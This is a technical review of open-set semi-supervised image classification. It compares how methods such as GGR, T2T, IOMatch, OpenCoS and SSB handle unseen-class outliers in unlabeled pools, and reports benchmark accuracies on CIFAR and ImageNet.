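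Chen and colleagues also calculate how GGR compares with a filter that rejects the whole unlabeled batch, including helpful images. They write the unlabeled gradient as β times the true supervised gradient plus orthogonal noise. If β is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.7 and λ is 1, the average progress along the supervised direction is 1 for the filter, 0.9 for training on everything and 1.25 for GGR. A good filter would keep the helpful images, so the calculation doesn't show that GGR would beat a good filter. The calculation also assumes that noise averages out, and it counts only progress on the supervised loss. Outliers that mainly add noise therefore don't reduce the measured progress, however much they change the features.

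### GGR's gains and limits

GGR can be added to other methods. Chen and colleagues combined it with OpenMatch, DAC and IOMatch, which trains on outliers as one additional class. They ran nine tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for each, with 5 to 25 labels per class and three random seeds. Accuracy on the seen classes rose in all 27 cases, which is hard to attribute to luck, but the gains were typically small. The median was just under half a percentage point, and most gains were smaller than the variation between seeds. The largest was 2.0 points, from 89.9% to 91.9%, for IOMatch on CIFAR-10 with five labels per class.

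On ImageNet-30 with 1% of the labels, the gains were 0.6 to 1.0 points. GGR also usually helped on a test that grouped unseen classes into one extra category, although DAC got slightly worse in two of the nine CIFAR settings.

Chen and colleagues also compared GGR with dropping opposed updates, as Fix-A-Step does, but without Fix-A-Step's blending. The tests used five labels per class on CIFAR and 1% of the labels on ImageNet-30.

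| Test | DAC | DAC, dropping | DAC, GGR | IOMatch | IOMatch, dropping | IOMatch, GGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 seen classes | 90.0% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 89.8% | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 seen | 55.0% | 53.7% | 58.2% | 55.4% | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 seen | 56.8% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet-30, 20 seen | 86.5% | 85.9% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 84.0% | 87.4% |

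Dropping opposed updates lowered accuracy in five of the eight cases, although it had mostly helped in the tests of Huang and colleagues. They had 400 labels per class, so their labeled batches gave a more reliable gradient direction. With five labels per class, noise in the labeled gradient may often make the rule discard a useful batch. GGR loses less when that happens. Its gains in this table reach 3.7 points, larger than in the main tests of the same settings. The table doesn't report variation between seeds, so the main tests are safer to rely on.

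GGR can also go wrong when the labeled gradient is noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore tried two variants that store the directions of the last d labeled gradients instead of using only the current one. The stricter variant removes every component of the unlabeled gradient that lies along the stored directions, whether helpful or not. With (1, 0) as the only stored direction, it would turn the helpful gradient (0.8, 0.3) into (0, 0.3). The milder variant removes only the components that oppose the stored directions. In a test with DAC, accuracy was 56.1% without GGR and 56.9% with the basic version. With ten stored directions, the strict variant reached 56.6% and the mild one 57.3%. The basic version added 11% to training time and under 4% to memory use.

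The best layers to correct with GGR also vary. By default, it corrects only the layers that compute the features, not the output heads. For DAC on CIFAR-10 with five labels per class, this raised accuracy from 86.7% to 87.6%, but correcting only the heads raised it to 90.4%. For IOMatch, correcting the feature layers worked better. A user with few labels would have trouble telling which choice is better. Chen and colleagues present GGR as a complement to better outlier detection and pseudo-labeling.

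## Training on the samples a filter rejects

A filter that discards images can lose both hard seen-class samples and unseen-class images that could still teach the network general visual features.

With few labels, discarding samples can reduce accuracy more than keeping the outliers does. *IOMatch* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023) compared methods using four labels for each of CIFAR-10's six animal classes. FixMatch reached 81.6% accuracy on these seen classes, while OpenMatch, which adds an outlier detector to FixMatch, reached 43.6%. When the test also included the vehicles as a single "unseen" class, OpenMatch's accuracy averaged over the seven classes was 14.4%. A classifier that calls every image unseen would score 1/7, or 14.3%, so OpenMatch was probably rejecting almost everything. Similarly, *SSB* found that with 25 labels per class, an OpenMatch-style filter let through only 0.47%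 of the pool's seen-class images.

Several methods therefore keep the rejected images in training and give them a different target.

### Predicting rotation

*Trash to Treasure* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) introduces T2T, a method that trains the network on every image using a task that needs no class label. T2T rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains an extra head to recognize the rotation. To tell that a truck is upside down, the network has to pick out things like wheels and road, but it doesn't have to assign the truck to one of the known classes.

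For the first 50,000 steps, T2T trains on the labels and the rotations. For the next 200,000, it also trains the classifier on pool images that pass a filter. The filter is a small network that takes an image's features and an encoding of its pseudo-label, such as "horse", and estimates whether they match. It learns from labeled images paired with right and wrong classes. T2T sets the cut-off with Otsu's method and re-sorts the pool every 20,000 steps.

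Huang and colleagues added the parts one at a time to UDA, a consistency method that compares predictions for an image and a heavily distorted copy. They used 250 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2,500 on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet photographs as outliers.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 50 seen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 39.7% | 53.2% |
| Baseline with rotation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| UDA | 88.8% | 64.8% |
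| UDA with rotation | 90.7% | 70.1% |
| UDA with rotation and a confidence filter | 90.8% | 71.2% |
| Full T2T | 91.5% | 73.2% |

Adding rotation improved UDA by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on CIFAR-100, and then adding the matching filter improved it by a further 0.8 and 3.1. Most of SeFOSS's improvement also came from self-supervision. The table doesn't show how much of the gain from rotation came from unseen classes, because rotation was also applied to the seen-class images. However, Huang and colleagues report that T2T's accuracy improved when they added more outliers to a CIFAR-10 pool, which suggests that the outliers were useful.

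When combined with FixMatch instead of UDA, T2T beat plain FixMatch in all eight tests, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Its filter detected outliers from another data set very well, with an AUROC of 99.9% for CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, but AUROC was only 74.1% when the outliers were the other 50 classes of CIFAR-100.

### One extra class for outliers

Rotation teaches the network nothing about the difference between trucks and animals. IOMatch adds a class for "unseen" and gives every pool image a target that covers the K seen classes and the extra one. It starts from OpenMatch's two heads. If p_k is the classifier's probability for class k and o_k is the output of that class's yes/no detector, the target is

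$$\tilde q_k=p_k\,o_k\quad(k\le K),\qquad \tilde q_{K+1}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\,(1-o_j)$$

Suppose the classifier gives an image of a truck, an unseen class, probabilities of 0.9 for horse and 0.1 for deer, and the detectors for those two classes output 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying each probability by its detector's output gives a target of 0.27 for horse and 0.02 for deer, and the remaining 0.71 goes to "unseen". For a hard-to-classify horse with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and detector outputs of 0.8 and 0.4, the target is 0.56 for horse, 0.12 for deer and 0.32 for "unseen". A third head with K+1 outputs learns to predict these targets from strongly augmented copies of the images, as long as the target's largest entry exceeds 0.5. Both images meet this condition and contribute to training, although FixMatch would skip the horse.

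IOMatch still filters pool images for its ordinary K-class head, which classifies the test images. This head trains on a pool image only if its confidence is above 0.95 and its "unseen" probability is below 0.5. The rejected images affect this head only through the features it shares with the third head.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the seen classes in eight CIFAR settings, including these six.

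| Seen classes | Labels per class | OpenMatch | T2T | FixMatch | IOMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | 4 | 43.6% | 73.9% | 81.6% | 89.7% |
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | 25 | 66.3% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| 20 of CIFAR-100 | 4 | 37.5% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| 20 of CIFAR-100 | 25 | 62.7% | 65.6% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| 80 of CIFAR-100 | 4 | 28.5% | 38.2% | 43.1% | 50.8% |
| 80 of CIFAR-100 | 25 | 61.2% | 63.9% | 64.4% | 64.8% |

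IOMatch was 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than FixMatch with four labels per class, but at most 1 point more accurate with 25 labels per class. These accuracies come from each run's best epoch, so they don't show any later decline. Some of the gain may also be largely unrelated to outliers. Li and colleagues point out that IOMatch also helps when the unlabeled data contains no outliers, because it learns from low-confidence images that FixMatch ignores.

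### Turning the task into a closed-set one

Grouping all outliers into one class, even trucks with airplanes, matches what networks already do, according to Ma, Gao and colleagues in *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning*. When they plotted the features learned by several safe methods, images from different unseen classes clustered together. They also examined which parts of an image drove the prediction. For seen classes, the network relied on the object, such as a cat's body, but for unseen classes it had learned no object to detect and relied on colors, edges and corners, which many classes share. This is a plausible explanation for the clustering, but the evidence consists of two-dimensional plots and a few example images.

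Their method represents each class by a prototype, the average feature vector of its labeled images. It first trains the network on the labels and on rotation prediction, then proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each pool image to its nearest prototype.
2. Treat images beyond a cut-off, again set by Otsu's method, as outliers.
3. Average the outliers' features to get one more prototype.
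4. Train on all K+1 classes with pseudo-labels and consistency, as if the pool held no foreign images.

If the network's confidence on an image is at most 0.95, the image gets a negative label instead. For example, if the network gives frog a probability below 0.05, training pushes that probability toward zero. The method then checks whether another class can be ruled out, and stops when only one class is left.

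When 30% of the pool came from unseen classes, Ma and colleagues reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 72.5% on CIFAR-100 and 40.8% on TinyImageNet. T2T, the next best method on all three, reached 89.0%, 69.8% and 39.1%. In an ablation on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 64.7% without any of the three losses on the pool and 70.0% with the consistency loss alone. Adding both pseudo-labels and negative labels raised it to 72.5%. Ma and colleagues compared K classes with K+1 only in feature plots, so it is unclear how much accuracy the extra class contributes.

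### Hard samples in the "unseen" class

As with Safe-Student's uniform targets, training on a wrongly rejected image can do more harm than discarding it. Suppose the network gives a blurry image of a deer a probability of 0.45 for "deer" and 0.5 for "unseen". Training with "unseen" as a hard label, a gradient step of size η on the logits lowers the "deer" logit by 0.45η and raises the "unseen" logit by 0.5η. The drop is larger when the network gives the correct class more probability. IOMatch's soft targets reduce this risk, because a target of 0.45 for "deer" leaves the "deer" logit unchanged.

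The method in *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch*, called DTS, shows how such a mistake can grow. DTS trains every pool image toward "unseen", but weights each one by an uncertainty score:

$$s(u)=\tfrac12\big(1-\max_k p_k(u)\big)+\tfrac12\,r_{K+1}(u)$$

Here p comes from a model with K classes and r from a separate model with K+1. If the first model's confidence in the deer is 0.5 and the second gives "unseen" a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.35. Neither model gives the deer an animal pseudo-label unless a class passes a threshold of 0.85, so "unseen" may be its only class target. Once training has raised its "unseen" probability to 0.8, the weight is 0.65. This is the same feedback loop that causes trucks to be labeled as horses, except that the wrong label here is "unseen".

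DTS limits the damage by keeping its two models separate. Each is a teacher-student pair with its own features, and only the K-class student classifies test images. That student trains on a pool image if the teacher's confidence exceeds both 0.85 and s(u). But when confidence is above 0.85, s(u) can't exceed 0.075 + 0.5 = 0.575, so the second condition never rejects an image that meets the first. By the published formulas, the "unseen" class therefore can't affect the classifier during this stage, and DTS's accuracy must come mostly from its teacher-student training.

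With 60% of the unlabeled pool from unseen classes and 100 labels per class, DTS reached 70.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, compared with 65.3% for FreeMatch. On CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, it reached 86.4%, behind FreeMatch at 88.5% and slightly behind IOMatch.

### Soft labels over the seen classes

An image from an unseen class can resemble some labeled classes more than others, as a gazelle looks more like a deer than like a truck. *OpenCoS* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2021) uses this similarity to set the training target. It first trains the network on the whole pool with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that makes the features of two distorted copies of an image similar to each other and different from those of other images. It then averages the features of each class's labeled images and computes sim_c(u), the cosine similarity between the features of a pool image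 u and the average for class c.

If the highest similarity is too low, OpenCoS treats the image as an outlier. The cut-off is two standard deviations below the labeled images' mean score. It may be too strict with four labels per class, because each labeled image makes up a quarter of the average it is compared with. A rejected image gets the soft label

$$q_c(u)=\frac{e^{\text{sim}_c(u)/0.1}}{\sum_{j}e^{\text{sim}_j(u)/0.1}}$$

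When the seen classes were CIFAR-10's ten classes, an image of a gazelle received a training target of about 78% for deer. If its similarities to the other nine classes were equal, its similarity to deer would need to be only about 0.35 higher to produce that target. An image of a pizza received about 10% for every class, which trains the network to spread its prediction evenly across the classes for that image. The rejected images also pass through their own batch-normalization layers, so they don't distort the statistics of the other images.

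Park and colleagues tested each part with four labels per class and a CIFAR-10 pool in which 80% of the images were house numbers. They started from ReMixMatch, an older semi-supervised method, and pre-trained every version with SimCLR.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReMixMatch | 22.5% |
| Discarding detected outliers | 50.9% |
| Soft labels for them instead | 55.3% |
| The same, with separate batch normalization | 56.7% |
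| The same, with confident pool images added to the labeled set | 58.0% |

Most of the improvement came from detecting the outliers, but training on them added another 5.8 points. Surprisingly, house numbers helped even though they resemble none of the ten classes. In a larger test, Park and colleagues took nine groups of ImageNet classes in turn as the seen classes and used all of ImageNet as the unlabeled pool. OpenCoS beat FixMatch in all nine, by 0.9 to 5.6 points.

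The pre-trained features worked well even without a semi-supervised method. With TinyImageNet outliers and four labels per class, a linear classifier trained on these features reached 58.2% accuracy, while ReMixMatch, starting from the same features, fell to 28.5%. OpenCoS reached 69.4%. Huang and colleagues had found SimCLR much worse than rotation in T2T, because SimCLR pushes apart images of the same class. OpenCoS uses SimCLR only before training the classifier, which may avoid this problem.

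### Adapting the nearest outliers

Huang, Tai and colleagues (2020), in *They are Not Completely Useless*, argue that only some outliers are worth keeping. If the seen classes are dogs and cats, for example, images of wolves can be more useful for training the classifier than images of birds. Their method, TOOR, treats images with confident predictions as seen-class and divides the rest into outliers to recycle and outliers to ignore.

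TOOR first trains the network to make a recyclable outlier's features more like those of the seen classes, without giving the outlier a class label. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the features of accepted images from those of rejected ones, while the feature layers learn to make the two harder to distinguish. Each rejected image has a weight w(u) that reflects how easily it transfers, so images that transfer more easily have more influence on this training. As training continues, adapted outliers can pass the confidence filter and join the seen-class images.

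This helps if the wolf image provides extra examples of fur and snouts. But adversarial training against the discriminator also removes the differences the filter relies on, so an outlier that TOOR adapts by mistake becomes harder to detect.

*Diverse Teacher-Students* reports mixed results for TOOR. With 30% of the pool from unseen classes, TOOR reached 78.9% on CIFAR-10, above the supervised baseline's 76.3% but below FixMatch's 81.5%. On STL-10, it reached 78.0%, above FixMatch's 67.1% but below FlexMatch's 85.8%. These scores don't isolate the effect of recycling.

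### Separate features for the classifier and the detector

SSB goes further and keeps FixMatch's pseudo-labels for outliers that the classifier labels confidently, using its detector only to recognize outliers at test time. Training the classifier and detector heads on the same features would change those features in conflicting ways, so SSB inserts a small two-layer network before each head to transform the features separately.

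The effect shows in an ablation on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class. Each cell gives accuracy on the seen classes, then AUROC.

| Layers before the heads | Without confident pool images | With them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1%, 89.7% | 90.3%, 63.5% |
| One network for both heads | 76.8%, 91.9% | 90.9%, 63.9% |
| A separate network for each | 78.5%, 90.9% | 91.7%, 94.8% |

Training on the confident images raised accuracy by at least 12 points in every row, but made the detector much worse unless each head had its own layers. SSB's detector also trains on "pseudo-negatives". If the detector scores a pool image below 0.01 for "horse", the image serves as a negative example for that class. These labels are seldom wrong, because it is easier to tell that a truck isn't a horse than to tell what it is. Adding them raised AUROC from 90.0% to 94.8%.

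The confidence threshold removed almost no outliers. Vehicles made up about 40% of the pool, and the reported precision and recall imply that nearly all of them got an animal pseudo-label. Yet accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.3% when the experimenters simulated a perfect filter by using the true labels to remove those vehicles. A detector filter tuned to keep about as many seen-class images gave an accuracy of 86.5%.

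The idea that outliers serve as extra variations of the seen classes fits the CIFAR-100 examples, where the network labeled pictures with a sea background as "sea". It fits trucks and horses less well. The CIFAR-10 experiment also used only one split of the data.

The approach also improved other methods on CIFAR-100 with 55 seen classes. Removing the filter from OpenMatch and adding SSB's detector training and separate layers raised OpenMatch's accuracy from 68.5% to 71.0% and its AUROC from 80.0% to 82.6%. T2T's accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but MTCF's rose by only 0.2. SSB's detector is still much worse at detecting kinds of outliers that weren't in the unlabeled data.

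### Pruning outlier directions from features

*Out-of-Distributed Semantic Pruning for Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) uses rejected images to change how the network classifies the accepted ones. In the paper's example, the pool contains orchids as outliers, and the network misclassifies a butterfly as a beetle because it gives too much weight to the flowers behind the butterfly. The method, OSP, adds a step to T2T that makes the classifier depend less on such features.

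OSP pairs each confident seen-class image with a rejected image that has the same top class. If z and o are their feature vectors, it removes most of the part of z that points along o:

$$z'=z-0.8\,\frac{z\cdot o}{\lVert o\rVert^2}\,o$$

If the butterfly's features are (3, 4) and the orchid's are (1, 0), the pruned features are (0.6, 4). OSP then trains the network to make the same prediction from the pruned features as from the original ones. For labeled images, it also trains the network to predict the correct class from the pruned features. At test time, the classifier uses the original features.

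When 60% of the unlabeled pool came from unseen classes, OSP was more accurate than T2T on TinyImageNet (52.1% versus 35.0%) and CIFAR-100 (70.9% versus 68.2%), but less accurate on CIFAR-10 (88.2% versus 89.3%). The TinyImageNet gain is surprising because OSP's AUROC there was only 54.4%, barely better than guessing, so many of the "outliers" it paired must have belonged to seen classes.

The ablation also gives reason to doubt that OSP works by removing the right outlier features. When Wang and colleagues paired images with random outliers instead of matching ones, accuracy on TinyImageNet was still 46.5%, which preserved about two thirds of the full gain. On CIFAR-100, random pairs gave 70.5% and matched pairs 69.1%, although the main results list 70.9% for the same setting. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making predictions robust to losing any part of the features. Removing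 random directions unrelated to outliers would test this.

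## Accuracy with and without a filter

Published comparisons conflict on whether a filter makes the final classifier more accurate than the same training without it. OpenMatch runs FixMatch only on the images that its outlier detector accepts. It beat plain FixMatch by more than 20 percentage points when Saito and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels per class, but trailed it by more than 30 points in a 2026 benchmark with fewer labels.

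### Adding unseen classes without removing seen ones

Most tests of safe methods fix the size of the unlabeled pool, so adding unseen-class images also removes seen-class ones, and either change could lower accuracy. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* calls this a confounding factor and finds it in the tests of DS3L and Safe-Student.

Two methods trained on the same pool can still be compared despite the confound, because they have the same seen-class images. But the confound distorts estimates of how much harm unseen classes cause, and therefore of how much a filter could gain by removing them.

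He and colleagues instead keep the seen-class images constant and only add unseen-class ones. Their CIFAR-10 test has five seen and five unseen classes, with 25,000 training images in each group and 20 labels per seen class. If the pool contains a fraction r_s of the seen-class images and a fraction r of the unseen-class ones, the unseen share of the pool is

$$\pi=\frac{r}{r_s+r}$$

In the first test, r rises from 0 to 1 in seven steps. r = 1 means that the pool includes all 25,000 unseen-class images, not that it has only unseen classes. The paper doesn't give r_s for this test, but it was probably 0.2, or 5,000 seen-class images, because the accuracies at r = 0.2 almost exactly match those at r_s = 0.2 in a second test, which varies r_s. In that case, unseen-class images made up half the pool at r = 0.2 and 83% at r = 1.

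The results at r = 0 show what a perfect filter would achieve, because removing every unseen-class image and keeping every seen-class one would turn any of the other pools into the r = 0 pool. He and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for every method and averaged the results over three random seeds. The CIFAR-100 test has 50 seen classes, also with 20 labels each.

| Method | CIFAR-10, r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 1 | CIFAR-100, r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 1 |
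|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% | 66.8% | 65.4% | 42.1% | 41.7% | 41.3% |
| VAT | 71.0% | 67.7% | 63.9% | 44.6% | 43.5% | 40.3% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 36.5% | 44.1% | 33.2% | 17.6% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 71.7% | 63.8% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 31.7% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 72.3% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 43.5% | 35.4% |
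| UASD | 61.8% | 61.9% | 61.8% | 41.5% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.2% | 24.8% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.6% | 47.3% | 36.7% | 32.9% | 29.2% |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2% | 63.4% | 50.9% | 44.8% | 39.3% | 24.1% |

On CIFAR-10, OpenMatch lost 24.0 points of accuracy between r = 0 and r = 1, and FixMatch lost 24.7. OpenMatch's detector therefore prevented almost none of the loss. OpenMatch was 6 to 11 points more accurate than FixMatch at every value of r, but it already led by 10 points at r = 0, when there were no unseen-class samples to filter out. The lead probably comes from another part of the method, such as the detector's consistency loss, or from the filter's rejection of doubtful seen-class images.

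MTCF did better. It lost 8.0 points but was still 7.5 points above the baseline at r = 1, where it had the best result of any method. A perfect filter would have prevented the 8.0-point loss.

UASD's accuracy hardly changed, but it was only 0.1 points above the baseline even with a clean pool. It again reached 61.8% when the pool had all 25,000 seen-class images and 5,000 unseen-class ones. UASD seems to have learned almost nothing from the pool, so there was almost no gain for unseen classes to reduce, and its stable accuracy is not good evidence of robustness. In its original tests, with 400 labels per class, it beat the baseline by about 3 points, so it may need more labels before its averaged predictions become useful.

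The CIFAR-100 results are worse for filters. With no unseen classes in the pool, OpenMatch was 5.5 points below the baseline and MTCF was 17.4 below. A perfect filter would not close these gaps, because there was nothing to filter out. OpenMatch lost much less than FixMatch as unseen classes were added, 7.5 points compared with 26.5, so its detector may have given some protection. But training on the labeled data alone would have been more accurate than either.

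### How much of the old effect was the confound

The second test by He and colleagues, which includes a pool with no seen-class images, helps separate the two causes. If r_s was 0.2 in the first test and r was 0.2 in the second, as seems likely from the matching numbers, the two tests give three comparable CIFAR-10 pools.

| Method | 5,000 seen | 5,000 seen and 5,000 unseen | 5,000 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
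| VAT | 71.0% | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 41.9% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 72.3% | 48.8% |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.6% | 55.5% |

FixMatch's accuracy falls 19.3 points between the first column and the last, with 12.8 points lost from removing seen-class images and 6.5 from adding unseen-class images. An old-style test with a pool of 5,000 images would compare only these two columns and attribute the whole drop to unseen classes. The confound is even larger for FreeMatch, where removing seen-class images accounts for 23.5 of the 27.2 points lost. For OpenMatch, adding unseen-class images accounts for 10.7 of the 15.8 points lost, so the old-style test would have been mostly right about the cause.

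Adding seen-class images can also offset the accuracy lost to unseen-class ones. With 5,000 unseen-class images in the pool, increasing the seen-class images from 5,000 to 25,000 raised MTCF's accuracy from 74.4% to 77.2%, equal to its accuracy with 5,000 seen-class images and no unseen-class ones. The same increase raised OpenMatch's accuracy by 4.3 points, while removing the unseen-class images would have raised it by about 10.7.

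### Which unseen classes were added

He and colleagues also kept r at 0.2 and changed where the unseen-class images came from. In one test, all of them came from a single class, either one of the five unseen CIFAR-10 classes or one of five handwritten digits from MNIST. The table shows averages over the five classes in each group.

| Method | No unseen classes | One CIFAR-10 class | One digit |
|---|---|---|---|
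| VAT | 71.0% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 69.9% | 60.3% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.8% | 59.7% |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2% | 63.2% | 69.1% |

For most methods, digits did more harm than photographs of unseen classes. This is surprising for MTCF, because digits should be easy to tell from photographs, and MTCF's detector was almost perfect on noise in its original tests. Batch normalization in ResNet-50 may be the reason, because distant outliers can distort its statistics even if a detector drops them from the loss.

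FixMatch behaved differently. Adding digits raised its accuracy by more than 8 points over the clean pool. Adding a single CIFAR-10 class gave anywhere from 50.4% with frogs to 71.0% with trucks, assuming the classes are in their usual order. The unseen classes may have helped, but FixMatch's clean-pool accuracy of 61.2% was slightly below the supervised baseline, which suggests that it wasn't working properly to begin with. The table of standard deviations omits FixMatch, so it's hard to say how much of these differences is noise.

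Spreading the same number of unseen-class images over more classes usually made them less harmful. VAT's accuracy rose from 60.6% with one class to 67.7% with five, and FlexMatch's from 65.8% to 71.5%. One possible reason is that many images from a single unseen class can get the same wrong pseudo-label, whereas images from several classes spread the errors over more seen classes. FixMatch was again an exception, with accuracy falling from 71.0% with one class to 44.1% with four before rising to 54.7% with five. Making some unseen classes rarer than others had little effect on most methods.

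Results on other data sets were less dramatic. On ImageNet-100 with 5,000 labels, FixMatch fell only from 28.2% to 25.4% as r rose from 0 to 1, and FreeMatch from 29.6% to 29.1%. OpenMatch scored between 5% and 6% at every level, including r = 0, so something other than unseen classes caused it to fail. On Letter, a data set of numerical measurements, MTCF fell from 70.6% to 51.2%, while OpenMatch lost only 2.2 points. On news articles, accuracy fluctuated so much between levels that no trend is clear for most methods.

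### Do unseen classes hurt or not?

In the abstract, He and colleagues conclude that unseen classes "do not necessarily impair" performance and can even improve it. That is true as worded, but most methods in their main tables lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 13 of the 15 semi-supervised methods were less accurate at r = 1 than at r = 0. The other two, UASD and ICT (which trains on blends of images), stayed within half a point of the baseline. On CIFAR-100, 13 of 14 methods lost accuracy, though several lost less than a point. The exception, UDA, rose from 38.0% to 39.6% but was still below the baseline.

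A method can be harmed in this sense without being unsafe, because it can lose accuracy and still beat the baseline. Nine of the 15 methods still did so on CIFAR-10 at r = 1, when about five sixths of the unlabeled pool probably came from unseen classes. These nine include plain pseudo-labeling and VAT, which have no outlier detector. Two of the five methods designed to be robust, OpenMatch and Fix-A-Step, fell below the baseline.

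The stability measures in the paper can make this harder to see. One is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy as r increases, which is −0.223 for FixMatch and −0.211 for OpenMatch. Another is the worst drop between neighboring levels:

$$\text{WAD}=\min_i\;\frac{\text{Acc}(r_{i+1})-\text{Acc}(r_i)}{r_{i+1}-r_i}$$

OpenMatch fell from 71.3% to 60.6% between r = 0 and r = 0.2, so its value is −0.107/0.2 = −0.535. A third measure, global magnitude, adds up how far the accuracies are from their average. The supervised baseline gets a perfect score on all three because it never uses the pool, so a method can score perfectly without learning anything from it.

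Global magnitude is also a poor measure of the size of the harm. VAT's global magnitude was lower for digits than for CIFAR-10 classes, even though the digits harmed it more, because all five digits harmed it about equally. The discussion of the results misreports FlexMatch's best change between neighboring levels as 0.166, which is its global magnitude. The tabulated best change is 0.020, so the praise for FlexMatch's stability there is based on the wrong number.

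Unseen classes did help methods that learn them as separate classes. He and colleagues tested two open-world methods, ORCA and SORL, with the same 100 CIFAR-10 labels. As r rose from 0.2 to 1, accuracy on the seen classes rose from 51.2% to 68.2% for ORCA and from 50.2% to 72.9% for SORL. At r = 1, SORL was more accurate than any of the 15 other methods, but with fewer unseen-class images its accuracy was well below the baseline.

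### FixMatch ahead of the filters

Wallin and colleagues had questioned whether unseen classes do harm two years earlier, in the paper that introduced SeFOSS. They compared methods in 12 settings, using either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for the seen classes and adding outliers from the other CIFAR set, house numbers or random noise. FixMatch had the highest accuracy on seen classes in every setting except CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and CIFAR-100 outliers, where OpenMatch led by 0.75 points.

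Each cell gives accuracy on the seen classes, then AUROC.

| Seen classes (labels) | Outliers | Baseline | FixMatch | MTCF | OpenMatch | SeFOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | CIFAR-100 | 54.5%, 0.62 | 92.7%, 0.66 | 83.0%, 0.81 | 92.2%, 0.93 | 91.5%, 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | Noise | 55.4%, 0.56 | 95.0%, 0.71 | 89.3%, 1.00 | 94.1%, 0.68 | 92.8%, 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (4,000) | CIFAR-100 | 75.6%, 0.74 | 94.1%, 0.69 | 89.9%, 0.84 | 94.8%, 0.96 | 93.7%, 0.92 |
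| CIFAR-100 (2,500) | CIFAR-10 | 34.6%, 0.61 | 72.0%, 0.46 | 40.5%, 0.82 | 20.8%, 0.66 | 68.5%, 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 (10,000) | CIFAR-10 | 59.1%, 0.71 | 77.7%, 0.51 | 62.9%, 0.80 | 41.0%, 0.77 | 77.6%, 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 (10,000) | Noise | 59.4%, 0.77 | 77.0%, 0.65 | 63.8%, 1.00 | 21.2%, 0.50 | 75.3%, 1.00 |

FixMatch was poor at recognizing outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the seen classes, its AUROC was close to chance when the outliers were CIFAR-10 images or house numbers. Wallin and colleagues conclude that methods designed for unseen classes matter mainly when the finished classifier has to recognize outliers. FixMatch does as well or better when the classifier only has to label images from the seen classes.

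OpenMatch's AUROC on random noise was low and varied widely between runs, averaging 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, but it still classified the seen classes well. On CIFAR-100, training often collapsed after reaching a much higher accuracy, and the final network was worse than the supervised baseline in all six settings.

Wallin and colleagues also varied the amount of contamination, using CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and outliers from CIFAR-100. They raised the unseen share to one half by only adding outliers, then raised it further by removing CIFAR-10 images. The first part of the experiment therefore avoids the confound criticized in the later re-evaluation. FixMatch and UDA showed no significant drop in accuracy while the unseen share was below 40%, which means that about 33,000 outliers could be added to a pool of 50,000 seen-class images with little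 effect. MixMatch began to lose accuracy at a lower unseen share.

Li and colleagues, however, found that adding outliers to the unlabeled data lowers FixMatch's accuracy. They used as few as four labels per class, whereas the experiment that varied contamination used 400.

### Two benchmarks that disagree about OpenMatch

Chen and colleagues ran all their methods in one codebase with the same data splits and distortions. The table shows their baseline scores, before they added gradient rectification. CIFAR-10 has six seen classes here, CIFAR-100 has 50 and ImageNet-30 has 20.

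| Data set | Labels | Supervised baseline | FixMatch | MTCF | OpenMatch | IOMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 per class | 26.7% | 83.7% | 40.7% | 47.3% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 per class | 29.3% | 90.7% | 45.6% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 per class | 38.3% | 93.5% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 per class | 18.2% | 52.3% | 30.7% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 per class | 44.1% | 69.0% | 55.0% | 65.7% | 70.4% |
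| ImageNet-30 | 1% | 31.9% | 73.9% | 49.3% | 58.6% | 85.2% |
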